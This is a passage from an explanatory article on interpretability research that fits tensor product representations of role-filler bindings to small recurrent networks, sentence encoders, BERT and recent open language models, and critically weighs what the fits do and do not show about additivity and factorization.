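The derivation for QMZ doesn't use the tensor product. It would also work if Q<sub>1</sub>, M<sub>2</sub> and the others were arbitrary, unrelated vectors. The formula therefore combines two claims that need separate evidence.

**Additivity** is the claim that each binding contributes the same vector in every list and that these contributions add up.

**Factorization** is the claim that each contribution comes from a filler vector and a role vector that also occur in other bindings. "Q in first position" would then share its filler vector with "Q in second position" and its role vector with "V in first position".

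Smolensky's explanation of systematicity needs factorization, since otherwise John as subject and John as object would have nothing in common.

The letters A and B from the earlier examples, with vectors [1, 2] and [3, 1], show what factorization requires beyond additivity. Suppose the contribution of a third letter, C, in first position is the sum of A's and B's contributions there. If filler vectors have only two entries and W loses no information, C's vector must be [1, 2] + [3, 1] = [4, 3]. The formula then implies that C's contribution in second position is also the sum of A's and B's contributions there. Under additivity alone, C's contribution in second position could be any vector.

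The prediction disappears if filler and role vectors have enough entries. Give A the filler vector [1, 0], B the vector [0, 1], first position the role vector [1, 0] and second position [0, 1]. The four flattened bindings are then

- A first: [1, 0, 0, 0]
- A second: [0, 1, 0, 0]
- B first: [0, 0, 1, 0]
- B second: [0, 0, 0, 1]

Multiplying W by one of these picks out one column of W. If

W = [5, 0, 1, −3; −2, 7, 1, 4],

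then A contributes [5, −2] in first position and [0, 7] in second, while B contributes [1, 1] and [−3, 4]. I chose these vectors arbitrarily, and any others would do equally well. The list AB becomes [5, −2] + [−3, 4] = [2, 2] and BA becomes [1, 1] + [0, 7] = [1, 8]. The formula still contains a tensor product, but W has turned into a lookup table with one column for each pair.

McCoy and colleagues demonstrated the problem with networks whose structure they knew. They built an encoder that gives every letter-role pair its own random vector and sums the vectors for a list. They left the encoder untrained so that training couldn't introduce any regularity among the pairs. They then trained a transformer decoder to copy lists from the encoder's vectors. All ten copies of this network scored above 99%. The tensor product fit also worked well when tested on pairs used in the fitting, even though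 the encoder contained no reusable filler or role vectors.

Among their other experiments, the fit to the letter networks used filler vectors with 20 entries for 26 letters, and role vectors with 20 entries for up to 21 bidirectional roles. W therefore couldn't give every pair an arbitrary vector, but the restriction was mild. For lists of nouns in language models, the filler vectors had 300 entries for 300 nouns and the role vectors had 100 entries for 12 roles, so W could have given each of the 3,600 pairs an arbitrary vector, like a lookup table. The same was possible for their simplest sentences, which used filler vectors with 100 entries for 96 nouns and verbs, and role vectors with 100 entries for three roles. Training may still have found reusable vectors in these cases, but a good fit doesn't show that it did.

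Smaller vectors would give a stronger test, but vectors that are too small can't capture the structure the network has. McCoy and colleagues therefore sometimes add a penalty for each dimension the vectors use. For each dimension, they square its values across all fillers, add the squares, and take the square root. They add the sum of these roots, multiplied by a constant λ, to the squared error, and do the same for the roles. A dimension adds no penalty only if it is zero for every filler or every role, so the fit tends to leave unnecessary dimensions unused. A direct test of factorization also requires withholding some pairs from the fitting and checking whether the formula predicts their contributions.

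### What a good fit leaves open

Even when additivity is well established, a role scheme that fits well may draw distinctions that the network doesn't make. For example, bidirectional roles can perfectly fit a network that uses left-to-right roles by giving "first of three" and "first of four" the same vector. In the DISCOVER paper, McCoy and colleagues accept this and say that one could simplify a successful model until further simplification made it worse. They don't do so, because they want to know whether networks use tensor product representations at all, not exactly which ones. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it means a bidirectional fit doesn't establish that the network keeps track of both ends of the list. Comparing it with the left-to-right and right-to-left fits gives a better idea of whether it does.

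Schemes with more roles also have more adjustable numbers, which might explain why some fit better than others. McCoy and colleagues reply that Wickelroles fit their letter networks worse than bidirectional roles, despite having 729 roles instead of 21. Left-to-right and right-to-left roles often fit very differently, even though they have equally many adjustable numbers. The number of roles therefore can't fully explain the differences in fit, though it could still contribute to a particular comparison.

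A good fit doesn't identify the binding operation either, since the formula covers a whole family of them, including holographic reduced representations.

A poor fit is harder to interpret than a good one because the researchers supply the role scheme. Failure could mean that the network doesn't use a tensor product representation or that nobody has guessed its roles. The 2018 paper lists this as a limitation. In a 2020 study, Soulos and colleagues had the fitted model learn its own role scheme, but McCoy and colleagues deliberately went back to specifying the roles by hand. They distinguish what information a vector contains from how the vector encodes it. By choosing lists, arithmetic and other inputs whose structure is well understood, they hope to settle the first question in advance and study only the second. Their results may therefore not carry over to ordinary text, where it is often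 unclear what the roles should be.

The method describes the network's vectors but doesn't explain how the network produces them. McCoy and colleagues compare themselves to a biologist who describes the structure of a finished feather without explaining how it grows. This limits their claim that one equation can replace a network's entire encoding process, because the equation needs a list of role-filler pairs that the researchers' own program has to prepare. For left-to-right roles, the program only has to count. For a role such as "adjective modifying the object", it has to parse the sentence, which is a large part of what the network itself must do.

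### Fitting and probing

Probing is a more common way to look for structure in a vector. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict one feature, such as the second letter of a list, from a network's vectors. If the probe succeeds on new lists, the vectors contain that information in a form the classifier can use.

Probing predicts symbols from vectors, while fitting a tensor product predicts vectors from symbols. A probe for the second letter can be perfectly accurate even if that letter affects only a tiny part of the vector, because the probe doesn't have to account for the rest. The fitted tensor product has to reproduce the whole vector, so anything the roles and fillers leave out adds to the misfit. McCoy and colleagues describe their aim as an exhaustive decomposition of the vectors.

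The two methods are nevertheless closely related. Zhang and McCoy point out that unbinding, like a linear probe, applies a linear operation to the vector. A linear probe can therefore identify the filler of a role wherever unbinding can recover it.

Accurate probes don't imply that a tensor product fits the network's vectors well. For example, a network might store six letters in six separate registers and fill the rest of its vector with numbers that depend irregularly on the whole list. Six probes could recover all the letters. A low R² would show that the tensor product formula misses most of the vector, but substitution accuracy might still be 100%, because the decoder, like the probes, might not use the irregular numbers.

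## Which small networks and sentence encoders have role-filler structure?

Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued that a network can behave systematically only by implementing a symbol system, but in 2009 Frank, Haselager and van Rooij reported a systematic network that they said contained no such system. In *Emergent latent symbol systems in recurrent neural networks*, Monner and Reggia (2013) suspected that networks of this kind learn symbols that aren't visible in their wiring. They trained their own network and analyzed it by hand to look for learned bindings, five years before McCoy and colleagues fitted tensor products to trained networks.

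Monner and Reggia's network is an LSTM, a recurrent network whose units hold their values over time and have gates that multiply the signals passing through them. It first receives facts about a scene one at a time, such as that object L1 is small, that L1 is a pyramid, and that L1 is on L4. It then receives a sentence, such as "the small pyramids are on the blue block", one speech sound at a time. Finally, it answers questions, such as which objects are the small pyramids. To do this, it has to remember which properties belong to which object. Monner and Reggia trained 20 copies, each on 5 million examples from more than 10 billion possible scenes. On average, a copy answered every question correctly in 95% of new trials.

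To find out how, the researchers removed parts of the network until any further removal made it much worse. A version about a third of the size learned the task equally well. When it receives the fact that L1 is small, a layer of gates multiplies the pattern for "small" by the pattern for L1, entry by entry, and the network adds the product to what it already holds. Gayler's Multiply-Add-Permute scheme binds vectors the same way. The gates supply the multiplication, so training only had to find suitable patterns.

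The network does not follow Gayler's scheme exactly. In that scheme, the same pattern for "small" is used to store a fact, retrieve it and recognize the answer. In the network, the patterns for retrieval and recognition matched in only about 26% of comparisons. Monner and Reggia derived a looser version, in which the patterns differ by constant factors that cancel out. Its predictions held in 98% of comparisons for a copy of the pared-down network but only 78% for a copy of the full one.

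The bindings also left out grammatical role. After processing "the red pyramid is on the blue block", the network had no record of whether the red thing was the subject or the object. The questions rarely depended on word order, and the network learned to ignore it.

### Lists of digits

Order matters much more when the task is to return a list unchanged. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues generated 50,000 lists of one to six digits and used 40,000 of them to train networks on this task. The networks were GRUs, which are gated recurrent networks like LSTMs but simpler, and the encoder's vector had 60 entries. There were three designs:

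- A **unidirectional** network reads and writes the list from left to right.
- A **bidirectional** network has two halves with 30 entries each, which work from opposite ends.
- A **tree-based** network combines digits in pairs, following a tree that the researchers supply.

McCoy and colleagues expected each network design to learn the matching type of role (left-to-right, bidirectional or tree positions). The table gives the substitution accuracy for each role scheme, averaged over five copies of each network.

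| Network | Its own accuracy | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Wickelroles | Tree | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unidirectional | 99.9% | 87% | 11% | 99% | 28% | 25% | 0% |
| Bidirectional | 83% | 10% | 12% | 18% | 17% | 13% | 1% |
| Tree-based | 99% | 4% | 7% | 8% | 10% | 96% | 1% |

Only the results for the tree-based network were as expected. Fitting the unidirectional network well requires roles that count from both ends. The fit is only 12 points worse with roles that count from the left alone, but it fails with roles that count from the right alone. McCoy and colleagues call the network's roles "mildly bidirectional", since a digit that is second of four has nearly the same role as one that is second of five.

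No scheme fits the bidirectional network. McCoy and colleagues suggest that it may use roles they didn't try, a code that isn't a tensor product, or no reliable code at all, which would explain its lower accuracy. But the lack of a reliable code can't fully explain the poor fits, because they also trained a network with a unidirectional encoder and a bidirectional decoder that copied 95% of lists correctly, and the best role schemes for it reached only 40%. Its vectors evidently record the order of the digits well enough for the decoder, in a form that none of these schemes captures.

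### The task and the decoder

McCoy and colleagues also trained the unidirectional network on three other tasks. The outputs below are for the input 4, 3, 6, 5, 1, 3. Interleaving takes digits alternately from the two ends of the list.

| Task | Output | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Wickelroles | Tree | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 3, 1, 5, 6, 3, 4 | 6% | 99% | 100% | 18% | 20% | 0% |
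| Interleave | 4, 3, 3, 1, 6, 5 | 27% | 18% | 99% | 63% | 36% | 0% |
| Sort | 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 90% | 90% | 92% | 88% | 89% | 89% |

The roles follow the order in which the network has to produce its output. A network that reverses lists starts with the last digit, and its roles count from the end. Interleaving draws on both ends, so roles that count from only one end don't work. Sorting requires only how often each digit occurs, which is what a bag of words records. The other schemes do about equally well on sorting because each becomes a bag of words if all its roles have the same vector.

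McCoy and colleagues conclude from this that recurrent networks learn compositional representations only when the task requires them, but their sorting networks with a tree-based decoder are an exception. For these networks, tree roles scored between 82% and 98%, and the bag of words scored below 30%. The networks kept some structure that sorting does not need, perhaps because the decoder has to place each digit in a tree.

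Combining each type of encoder with each type of decoder shows which half matters more. For copying, the best role schemes and their substitution accuracies were:

| | Unidirectional decoder | Bidirectional decoder | Tree-based decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unidirectional encoder** | bidirectional, 99% | bidirectional and Wickelroles, 40% | tree, 88% |
| **Bidirectional encoder** | bidirectional, 92% | bidirectional, 18% | tree, 84% |
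| **Tree-based encoder** | bidirectional, 87% | Wickelroles, 57% | tree, 96% |

Networks with the same decoder mostly have the same best scheme, whatever their encoder. This makes sense because training adjusts the encoder until the decoder can use its vectors. The encoder still has some influence, since with a unidirectional decoder, tree roles score 53% if the encoder is tree-based and no more than 25% otherwise.

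The pattern is less clear for other tasks. Networks with tree-based decoders reversed or interleaved at least 91% of lists correctly, but the best scheme for them, tree positions, scored between 37% and 61%.

### Do the digits have reusable vectors?

These fits used filler and role vectors with 20 entries each, though there were only ten digits. For schemes with six roles, W could therefore have given every digit-role pair its own arbitrary contribution. The high scores are good evidence of additivity, but by themselves they provide little evidence of factorization.

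A further check gives some evidence for factorization. McCoy and colleagues fitted a reversing network again with vectors of different sizes, keeping the product of the two sizes at 60:

| Entries per filler | Entries per role | Substitution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 3 | 14% |
| 12 | 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 6 | 99% |
| 6 | 10 | 92% |
| 3 | 20 | 82% |
| 2 | 30 | 4% |

Accuracy is highest with six entries per role, the fewest that allow six right-to-left positions to have linearly independent vectors. The fit with three entries per filler is more informative, because ten digits can't have linearly independent vectors with only three entries each. Any relationship between the digits' vectors therefore has to recur in every position. An arbitrary lookup table would not have this regularity, but the fit got 82% of lists completely right, so the digits in this network apparently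 share a good deal of structure across positions.

The same check shows that the formula needs W. Without W, accuracy never exceeded 0.1%, even when the tensor product had 60 entries like the network's vectors, so those vectors are not plain tensor products.

McCoy and colleagues also replaced the tensor product with binding operations that need fewer parameters. Entry-by-entry multiplication, the operation in Monner and Reggia's network, reached 99% on the reversing network when the vectors had 60 entries. It needed about 4,600 parameters, compared with 24,000 for the usual tensor product fit. Circular convolution reached 96% with right-to-left roles but only 7% with bidirectional ones. Bidirectional roles can imitate right-to-left ones, so the fitting procedure must have missed a good solution, which is a reason for caution about other low scores.

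Some recurrent networks don't give each position an independent vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found that their smallest GRUs mark an item's position by the magnitude of its vector, while larger ones keep each position in a separate linear subspace.

### Four sentence encoders

The 2018 paper also covers four networks that turn an English sentence into a single vector. They date from 2013 to 2017 and are now mainly of historical interest:

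- **InferSent** is a bidirectional recurrent network. Its training task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.
- **Skip-thought** is a recurrent network that learned to predict the sentence before or after a given one.
- **SST**, the Stanford sentiment model, is a tree-based network that learned to rate film reviews.
- **SPINN** is a tree-based network with the same training task as InferSent.

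The table compares tree roles with a bag of words. Error is relative to a fit to random vectors, and lower is better. "Same label" is the proportion of sentence pairs for which a classifier made the same inference judgement with the fitted vectors as with the original ones.

| Encoder | Error, tree | Error, bag of words | Same label, tree | Same label, bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 0.16 | 0.19 | 77% | 71% |
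| Skip-thought | 0.42 | 0.45 | 36% | 37% |
| SST | 0.17 | 0.27 | 67% | 49% |
| SPINN | 0.18 | 0.25 | 76% | 58% |

A bag of words often does nearly as well as any structured scheme for these encoders, although for digit lists it was useless unless the task was sorting. McCoy and colleagues found no marked difference between the schemes on rating film reviews, recognizing paraphrases or judging similarity. They describe the gains from structure on the inference task as rather modest, which is fair for InferSent, but the gain for each of the tree-based encoders is 18 points, which is substantial. No scheme fits Skip-thought well, and agreement with the original is about what random choice among the three labels would give.

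McCoy and colleagues then tested their sentence equations, such as the one with "I see now", on the four encoders. The equations associated with a bag of words held least well for every encoder. With Skip-thought, for example, their two sides differed by 0.51 of the average distance between vectors, compared with 0.24 for the equations associated with bidirectional roles. So even Skip-thought's vectors reflect word order to some extent.

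The equations for bidirectional roles came closest to holding, but this is weak evidence that the encoders use such roles, because these equations are the easiest to satisfy. Any equation that holds for bidirectional roles also holds for left-to-right roles, right-to-left roles and a bag of words, since these ignore some of the distinctions that bidirectional roles make.

McCoy and colleagues leave three explanations open:

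1. The vectors are a bag of words plus some incomplete information about structure. This is the explanation they favour.
2. The vectors have systematic structure, but with roles that nobody tested.
3. The vectors encode structure in some way that isn't a tensor product.

The first explanation fits the sorting result, because the encoders' training may not have required much structure. Other researchers had shown that a model could do very well on InferSent's training task while ignoring word order.

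### Letting a network find the roles

The second explanation is hard to test if people have to devise every role scheme by hand. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduced ROLE, a model that learns the role scheme along with the rest of the tensor product.

ROLE starts with a fixed number of role vectors, 50 in these experiments, without assigned meanings. A small recurrent network reads the input and gives each word positive weights over the 50 roles that add up to 1. The word's role vector is the weighted average of the 50 role vectors. The rest of the formula is unchanged, and training adjusts everything together to reproduce the target network's vectors. A penalty encourages ROLE to put all of a word's weight on one role and not to use the same role twice in one input.

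Soulos and colleagues applied ROLE to a GRU that had learned SCAN, an artificial language of commands. The network translates "jump opposite left", for example, into the actions turn left, turn left, jump. It got 98.47% of the test commands right. None of the role schemes designed by people came close to fitting it. Wickelroles reached 44%, and the other five stayed below 11%. ROLE's results depended on how strictly each word had to have a single role:

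- With the weighted averages that it learned, the substitution accuracy was 94.83%.
- When Soulos and colleagues replaced each average with the role that had the largest weight, it fell to 81.71%.
- When they kept those single roles and fitted a new tensor product to them, it rose to 92.44%.

The last of these figures is the most informative because it was obtained with a single role for each word, and ROLE used only 16 of the 50 roles available. If a word's role could be a weighted average, it could differ slightly in every command, and the roles would explain little.

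Soulos and colleagues then worked out by hand what the roles meant. In "jump around left after walk thrice", ROLE assigns these numbers:

| jump | around | left | after | walk | thrice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 36 | 8 | 17 | 4 | 46 |

Role 17 occurs only in commands that contain "after", which signals that the decoder should carry out the second part first. Role 8 marks the last word before "after", and role 46 marks the last word of the whole command. Marking last words is useful because "twice" and "thrice" always come at the end of a part. A list of 47 such rules predicts every role in 98.7% of commands. This is a large simplification, since each of the 151,688 words in the commands could in theory need its own rule.

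But some of the rules are odd. In a command without "and" or "after", "opposite" has role 8 if the command ends in "twice", role 34 if it ends in "thrice" and role 2 otherwise. The vector is still a sum of bindings, but what "opposite" adds to it depends on another word, so the choice of roles captures some of the interaction between words. Soulos and colleagues admit that the scheme is convoluted and suggest that this could explain why networks trained on SCAN often fail on commands that differ systematically from those in training, but they didn't test the idea.

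The fit also doesn't show whether the representation factors into fillers and roles. The filler vectors had 100 entries for a small set of command words, and the role vectors had 50 entries for 50 roles, so W could have worked as a lookup table.

When Soulos and colleagues applied ROLE to the four sentence encoders, the learned roles reduced the squared error relative to a bag of words by about 40% for SST, 21% for SPINN and 7% for InferSent, but increased it by 5% for Skip-thought. For SST, ordinary tree roles did almost as well as the learned ones. Soulos and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of compositional structure in these encoders. These results make it less likely that researchers had overlooked a suitable role scheme, though ROLE could have missed one too.

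Small differences between schemes mean little here. On InferSent, tree roles had almost twice the error of a bag of words in this study, but slightly less in 2018. Since tree roles can reproduce a bag of words, their higher error must come from how they were fitted, not from a lack of expressive power.

### Perceptrons and transformers

ROLE needs one vector for the whole input, so Soulos and colleagues did not apply it to transformers, which produce one vector per token. In 2026, McCoy and colleagues dealt with this by changing the transformer. They used lists of one to six letters and four types of network:

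- a multi-layer perceptron, which processes the whole list at once through successive layers
- a GRU
- a standard transformer, whose decoder has access to one vector for each letter
- a "bottleneck" transformer, whose decoder has access only to the vector at the first letter, so that this vector has to represent the whole list

They trained ten networks of each type to copy lists, ten to reverse them and ten to interleave them, and all 120 networks were nearly perfect. Bidirectional roles fitted every type well. The lowest average substitution accuracy was 97.3%, for bottleneck transformers that reverse lists, and every other combination of network and task averaged above 99%. Wickelroles did worse in every case. A bag of words failed on all three tasks but worked well for networks that McCoy and colleagues trained to sort.

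These results extend the 2018 findings to networks without recurrence. A perceptron doesn't process a list from left to right, so its roles can't be a by-product of processing letters in sequence. Attention can also combine several bindings in one vector, as the bottleneck transformer shows.

The standard transformer is a weaker test because each of its vectors probably needs to represent only one letter. McCoy and colleagues fitted each vector with a single binding, so the fit can't test whether bindings are summed. The good fit shows that a letter's vector depends mainly on the letter and its position, and very little on the other letters in the list.

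As with digits, left-to-right roles generally fitted the copying networks better than right-to-left roles did, while right-to-left roles generally fitted the reversing networks better. There were exceptions, so the task does not completely determine the roles.

Zhang and McCoy obtained their near-perfect substitution accuracy with simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs on lists of exactly six items drawn from a vocabulary of 20. Because the length is fixed, the first item is always sixth from the end, so left-to-right, right-to-left and bidirectional roles are equivalent. The fits therefore can't show whether a network encodes an item's position from the start of the list, the end, or both.

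Zhang and McCoy also checked additivity without fitting, by predicting one list's vector from those of three others, such as VMZ from QMZ, QS and VS. They compared each result with the vectors of all the lists in the test, including the three used in the calculation. The correct list was the closest match 99.2% of the time.

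## How well do tensor products fit large language models?

A transformer language model produces many vectors that researchers could try to fit with a tensor product. For example, GPT-OSS-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, splits "The spy helped the poet." into six tokens, counting the full stop, and produces a vector of 2,880 numbers for each token in each of 25 layers. Any of these 150 vectors could contain bindings. Researchers can look for one vector that sums up the sentence or try to fit all 150.

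### An early result for BERT

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?*, applied the 2018 fitting method to BERT, a transformer that Google trained to fill in missing words. Each of BERT's vectors can draw on the words to both sides. The researchers probed each layer and found surface features of a sentence in the lower layers, syntactic features in the middle and semantic features at the top. Information about phrases was clearest in the lower layers and became less clear higher up.

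"What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?" concluded from its tensor product fits that BERT's way of combining words "mimics classical, tree-like structures". On this reading, a word's role is its place in the sentence's tree rather than its place in the word order. BERT is small and old by present standards, and later fits to language models have had more mixed results.

### The vector at the full stop

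In 2026, McCoy and colleagues fitted tensor products to seven language models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. The method requires a model's internal vectors, so they needed models with public weights. From the newest release in each family, they took the largest model that ran on a single A100 graphics processor. GPT-2-XL dates from 2019, and all seven are much smaller than the largest models in use.

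They chose the vector at the full stop. In these models, a token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so the vector at the full stop is the first that can draw on the whole sentence. Earlier researchers had also reconstructed much of the preceding text from the vectors of punctuation marks.

McCoy and colleagues first checked that the full stop's vector records the sentence. They trained a separate decoder, a six-layer transformer, to write out the preceding text from that vector alone. They did this for five layers of each model, ranging from the first to the last, and counted an answer as correct only if every word was right. Then they fitted tensor products to the same vectors and gave the fitted versions to the same decoder, without training it any further.

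| Text | Example | Decoder's accuracy with the model's own vectors | Accuracy with the best-fitting roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists | lion, trouble, kindness, pepper, rubber | typically above 85% | about the same (bidirectional roles) |
| Simple sentences | The spy helped the poet. | 100% | 100% (subject, verb, object) |
| Complex sentences | The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer. | typically above 50% | higher than with the model's own vectors (bidirectional roles) |

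The lists had three to five nouns from a vocabulary of 300, with no noun repeated. Besides bidirectional roles and a bag of words, McCoy and colleagues tried "predecessor" roles, in which "trouble" has the role "after lion". Because no noun repeats, these roles contain enough information to reconstruct any list, and there are 301 of them, compared with 12 bidirectional roles. They still fitted substantially worse, so the models seem to record a word's position in the list more than which word it follows.

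The simple sentences are an easy test, so the perfect scores on them are less impressive than they seem. McCoy and colleagues generated all 102,400 combinations of 80 subjects, 16 verbs and 80 objects, and used 80% of them for fitting. Only those three words vary, and each is always in the same position. The subject is always the second word, for example, so we can't tell from these sentences whether the model records its role as "subject" or as "second word".

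### Word order or grammar?

McCoy and colleagues compared bidirectional roles with syntactic ones, which they defined as the path from a word to the main verb in a diagram of the sentence's grammar. The complex sentences can distinguish between these two kinds of role. They follow six basic patterns, including passives, subordinate clauses and pairs of clauses joined by "and", with optional adjectives and relative clauses.

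Removing "polite" from the example in the table changes every word's bidirectional role. "Runner", for instance, moves from third of twelve words to second of eleven. The syntactic roles stay the same, so "runner" is still the subject of the main verb. Bidirectional roles fitted the full stop's vector substantially better than syntactic roles, which should have fitted well if the models organized that vector by grammar.

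Bidirectional roles may have performed best because the decoder had learned to write out the words in order, which might favour roles based on order. McCoy and colleagues therefore trained new decoders to produce a grammatical analysis of the sentence, in two different formats, and gave them the same fitted vectors. Bidirectional roles still performed best. They conclude that the full stop's vector mainly records the sequence of words, and that a decoder can work out the grammar from the sequence.

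The poor fit of the syntactic roles is more informative here than the good fit of the bidirectional ones. Because there are only six basic patterns, a word's position and the sentence's length often reveal the word's grammatical role, so bidirectional roles can capture some grammar too. The poor fit of the syntactic roles doesn't show that the models ignore grammar, since they may record it in the vectors of other tokens. The result also doesn't contradict the one for BERT, which is a different kind of network.

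### How much of the vector does the formula reproduce?

Zhang and McCoy also measured R², the share of the variation that the fit reproduces, because the decoder's accuracy doesn't show how closely the formula matches the numbers in the vector. Their sentences have the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs, which gives 29,645 combinations. They fitted the formula to the final-layer vector at the full stop in three language models. They also fitted it to vectors from three embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for purposes such as search.

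| Model | Type | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | embedding model | 0.94 |
| EmbeddingGemma | embedding model | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | embedding model | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | language model | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | language model | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-13B | language model | 0.64 |

Zhang and McCoy suggest that tensor products fit the language models less well because nobody trained the models to represent a sentence in the vector at its full stop. A language model uses that vector to predict what comes next, and the prediction may depend on how the words combine.

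Apart from rounding errors and shortcomings in the fitting, the misfit must come from interaction, meaning numbers in the vector that depend jointly on two or three of the subject, verb and object. Only these three words vary in the experiment, so they completely determine the vector. The filler and role vectors also had enough entries to give each of the 159 word-role pairs (77 subjects, 5 verbs and 77 objects) its own arbitrary contribution, so a failure to reuse fillers across roles can't explain the misfit.

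There are signs that the fitting fell short. In a further experiment with the embedding models, Zhang and McCoy used the same settings on fewer sentences. R² on ordinary test sentences rose from 0.92 to 0.99 for EmbeddingGemma, and it also rose for the other two models. The values in the table may therefore understate how well the formula can fit the embedding models, and perhaps the language models too.

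A few unusually large vector entries could also strongly influence Zhang and McCoy's R², which seems to be for unscaled vectors. If they had rescaled every entry to the same spread, as McCoy and colleagues did, the mean squared error would be close to 1 − R², or about 0.29 for Qwen3-8B, but they report 0.035.

The further experiment also tested whether the bindings share their parts. Zhang and McCoy withheld seven nouns from the subject role and seven others from the object role, then tested the fit on sentences that contained the withheld noun-role pairs. The average R² was 0.95, compared with 0.97 for sentences without them. The formula could predict what "professor" contributes as a subject after being fitted to sentences that used it only as an object. This is good evidence of factorization in the embedding models, but Zhang and McCoy did not repeat the test with language models.

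Both studies include GPT-OSS-20b and OLMo-2-13B. McCoy and colleagues replaced the models' full-stop vectors with fitted ones and still recovered every simple sentence, while Zhang and McCoy found that the formula misses 26% and 36% of the variation. The studies used slightly different sentences, but the obvious explanation is that the decoder doesn't need the missing part. The language model itself might still need it.

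### Replacing the input of GPT-OSS-20b

To find out what the language model itself can do with fitted vectors, McCoy and colleagues ran a larger experiment with GPT-OSS-20b. They gave it six tasks:

- **Arithmetic:** calculate an expression such as 7 + −6 * 3.
- **Syllogisms:** given "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters", choose the first of four listed conclusions that follows.
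- **Code execution:** read two short Python functions and two lists of letters, and give the result of applying one of the functions to one of the lists.
- **Passivization:** turn an active sentence into a passive one.
- **Tense:** change a sentence from the past to the present, which requires finding the subject of each verb to choose between "help" and "helps".
- **Question formation:** turn a statement into a yes/no question.

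Left to itself, the model got 76% of the syllogisms and 94% of the passives right, and more than 96% on each of the other tasks. The experiment then had four steps:

1. Record the model's vectors for many prompts, at every token of the input and in all 25 layers.
2. Fit one linearly transformed TPR to each layer. All tokens in a layer share the same filler vectors, role vectors, W and b.
3. For new prompts, compute all the input vectors from the formula and put them in place of the model's own.
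4. Let the model write its answer, and check whether the answer is correct.

McCoy and colleagues kept the model's own vectors for the instructions and worked examples at the start of each prompt. This text is the same in every prompt for a task and comes before the input, so its vectors never change. They replaced the vectors for the formatting markers after the input, because those can contain information about the input. When the model starts to answer, all its information about the input therefore comes from the formula. The model still computes its own vectors for the tokens of the answer.

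The work took a little over 3,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, which is why McCoy and colleagues used only one model.

### One sentence under five role schemes

The formula needs a list of bindings for every token, and McCoy and colleagues compared five ways of drawing up that list. For "The spy helped the poet" in the passivization task, the vector at "helped" would contain these bindings:

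| Role scheme | Bindings at "helped" |
|---|---|
| Bag of words | The, spy and helped, all with the role "present" |
| Bidirectional, own token only | helped: third from the start, last so far |
| Bidirectional, all tokens so far | The: first from the start, third from the end; spy: second from both ends; helped: third from the start, last so far |
| Task-specific, own token only | helped: verb |
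| Task-specific, all tokens so far | The: subject's article, as recorded at the verb; spy: subject noun, as recorded at the verb; helped: verb, as recorded at the verb |

Under the last scheme, the formula for this vector is

E<sub>helped</sub> = W(the ⊗ r<sub>article, verb</sub> + spy ⊗ r<sub>subject, verb</sub> + helped ⊗ r<sub>verb, verb</sub>) + b.

Each role has two parts, the place of the word and the place of the token whose vector records it. The vector at "poet" contains five bindings, one for each word so far. In that vector, "spy" has the role "subject noun, as recorded at the object noun", so its binding adds different numbers there than at "helped". The five vectors contain 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 bindings in total, whereas the schemes in which each vector records only its own token have five.

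McCoy and colleagues chose two-part roles because a word should affect some tokens differently from others. In "The tall poet helped the spy", "tall" describes the poet, so it probably changes the vector at "poet" differently from the vector at "spy". Attention could produce these differences, since the information it moves from one token to another depends on both tokens.

The other tasks have their own roles. In arithmetic, a role might be "second digit, negative, after a plus sign". In the code task, it might be "second letter of the list y, which comes first". In a syllogism, it might be "adjective of the predicate noun in the second premise".

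### How the model performed

On all six tasks, the model did best with task-specific roles that cover all tokens so far. With these roles, its accuracy was within 2.36 percentage points of what it achieves with its own vectors. The gap was largest in arithmetic.

Because this scheme beat the two that give each token only its own binding, McCoy and colleagues think the model combines several bindings in each vector. Because it also beat the bidirectional roles, they think the bindings reflect the structure of the task. The second conclusion is less well supported, since bidirectional roles that cover all tokens so far were only slightly worse on the three language tasks.

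This experiment also tests factorization more strictly than the full-stop fits. Passivization has 1,130 task-specific roles, but the role vectors have only 50 entries. The contributions of "spy" in its various roles must therefore be mixtures of the same 50 vectors at most, so W can't serve as a lookup table for every possible pair. The restriction is somewhat looser than these numbers suggest because many pairs never occur, such as a noun in the role of an article.

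For the arithmetic problem 7 + −6 * 3, the fitted vectors contain one contribution from the 6 and another from the 3, but nothing that depends on both digits. The model still gets the right answer nearly always, so it must be able to combine the two numbers after the input ends. If it normally does some of this work earlier, the formula would leave out the result, which might be why arithmetic has the largest gap.

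Another limitation is that the measure counts correct answers without comparing each answer to the one the model normally gives. On syllogisms, where the model is wrong about a quarter of the time, the model could get a similar score with the fitted vectors while making different mistakes.

### Do more roles explain the better fit?

Task-specific roles usually outnumber bidirectional ones, which might explain why they fit better. For the two schemes that cover all tokens so far, the numbers of roles are:

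| Roles | Code execution | Arithmetic | Question formation | Passivization and tense (each) | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific | 3,771 | 185 | 1,283 | 1,130 | 1,772 |
| Bidirectional | 1,329 | 94 | 1,038 | 993 | 1,956 |

McCoy and colleagues give several reasons to think that the number of roles isn't decisive. In syllogisms, the task-specific scheme does best despite having fewer roles. In the code task, the 99 task-specific roles that cover only a token itself do slightly better than 1,329 bidirectional roles that cover all tokens so far. For word lists, the predecessor roles do worse than a scheme with far fewer roles.

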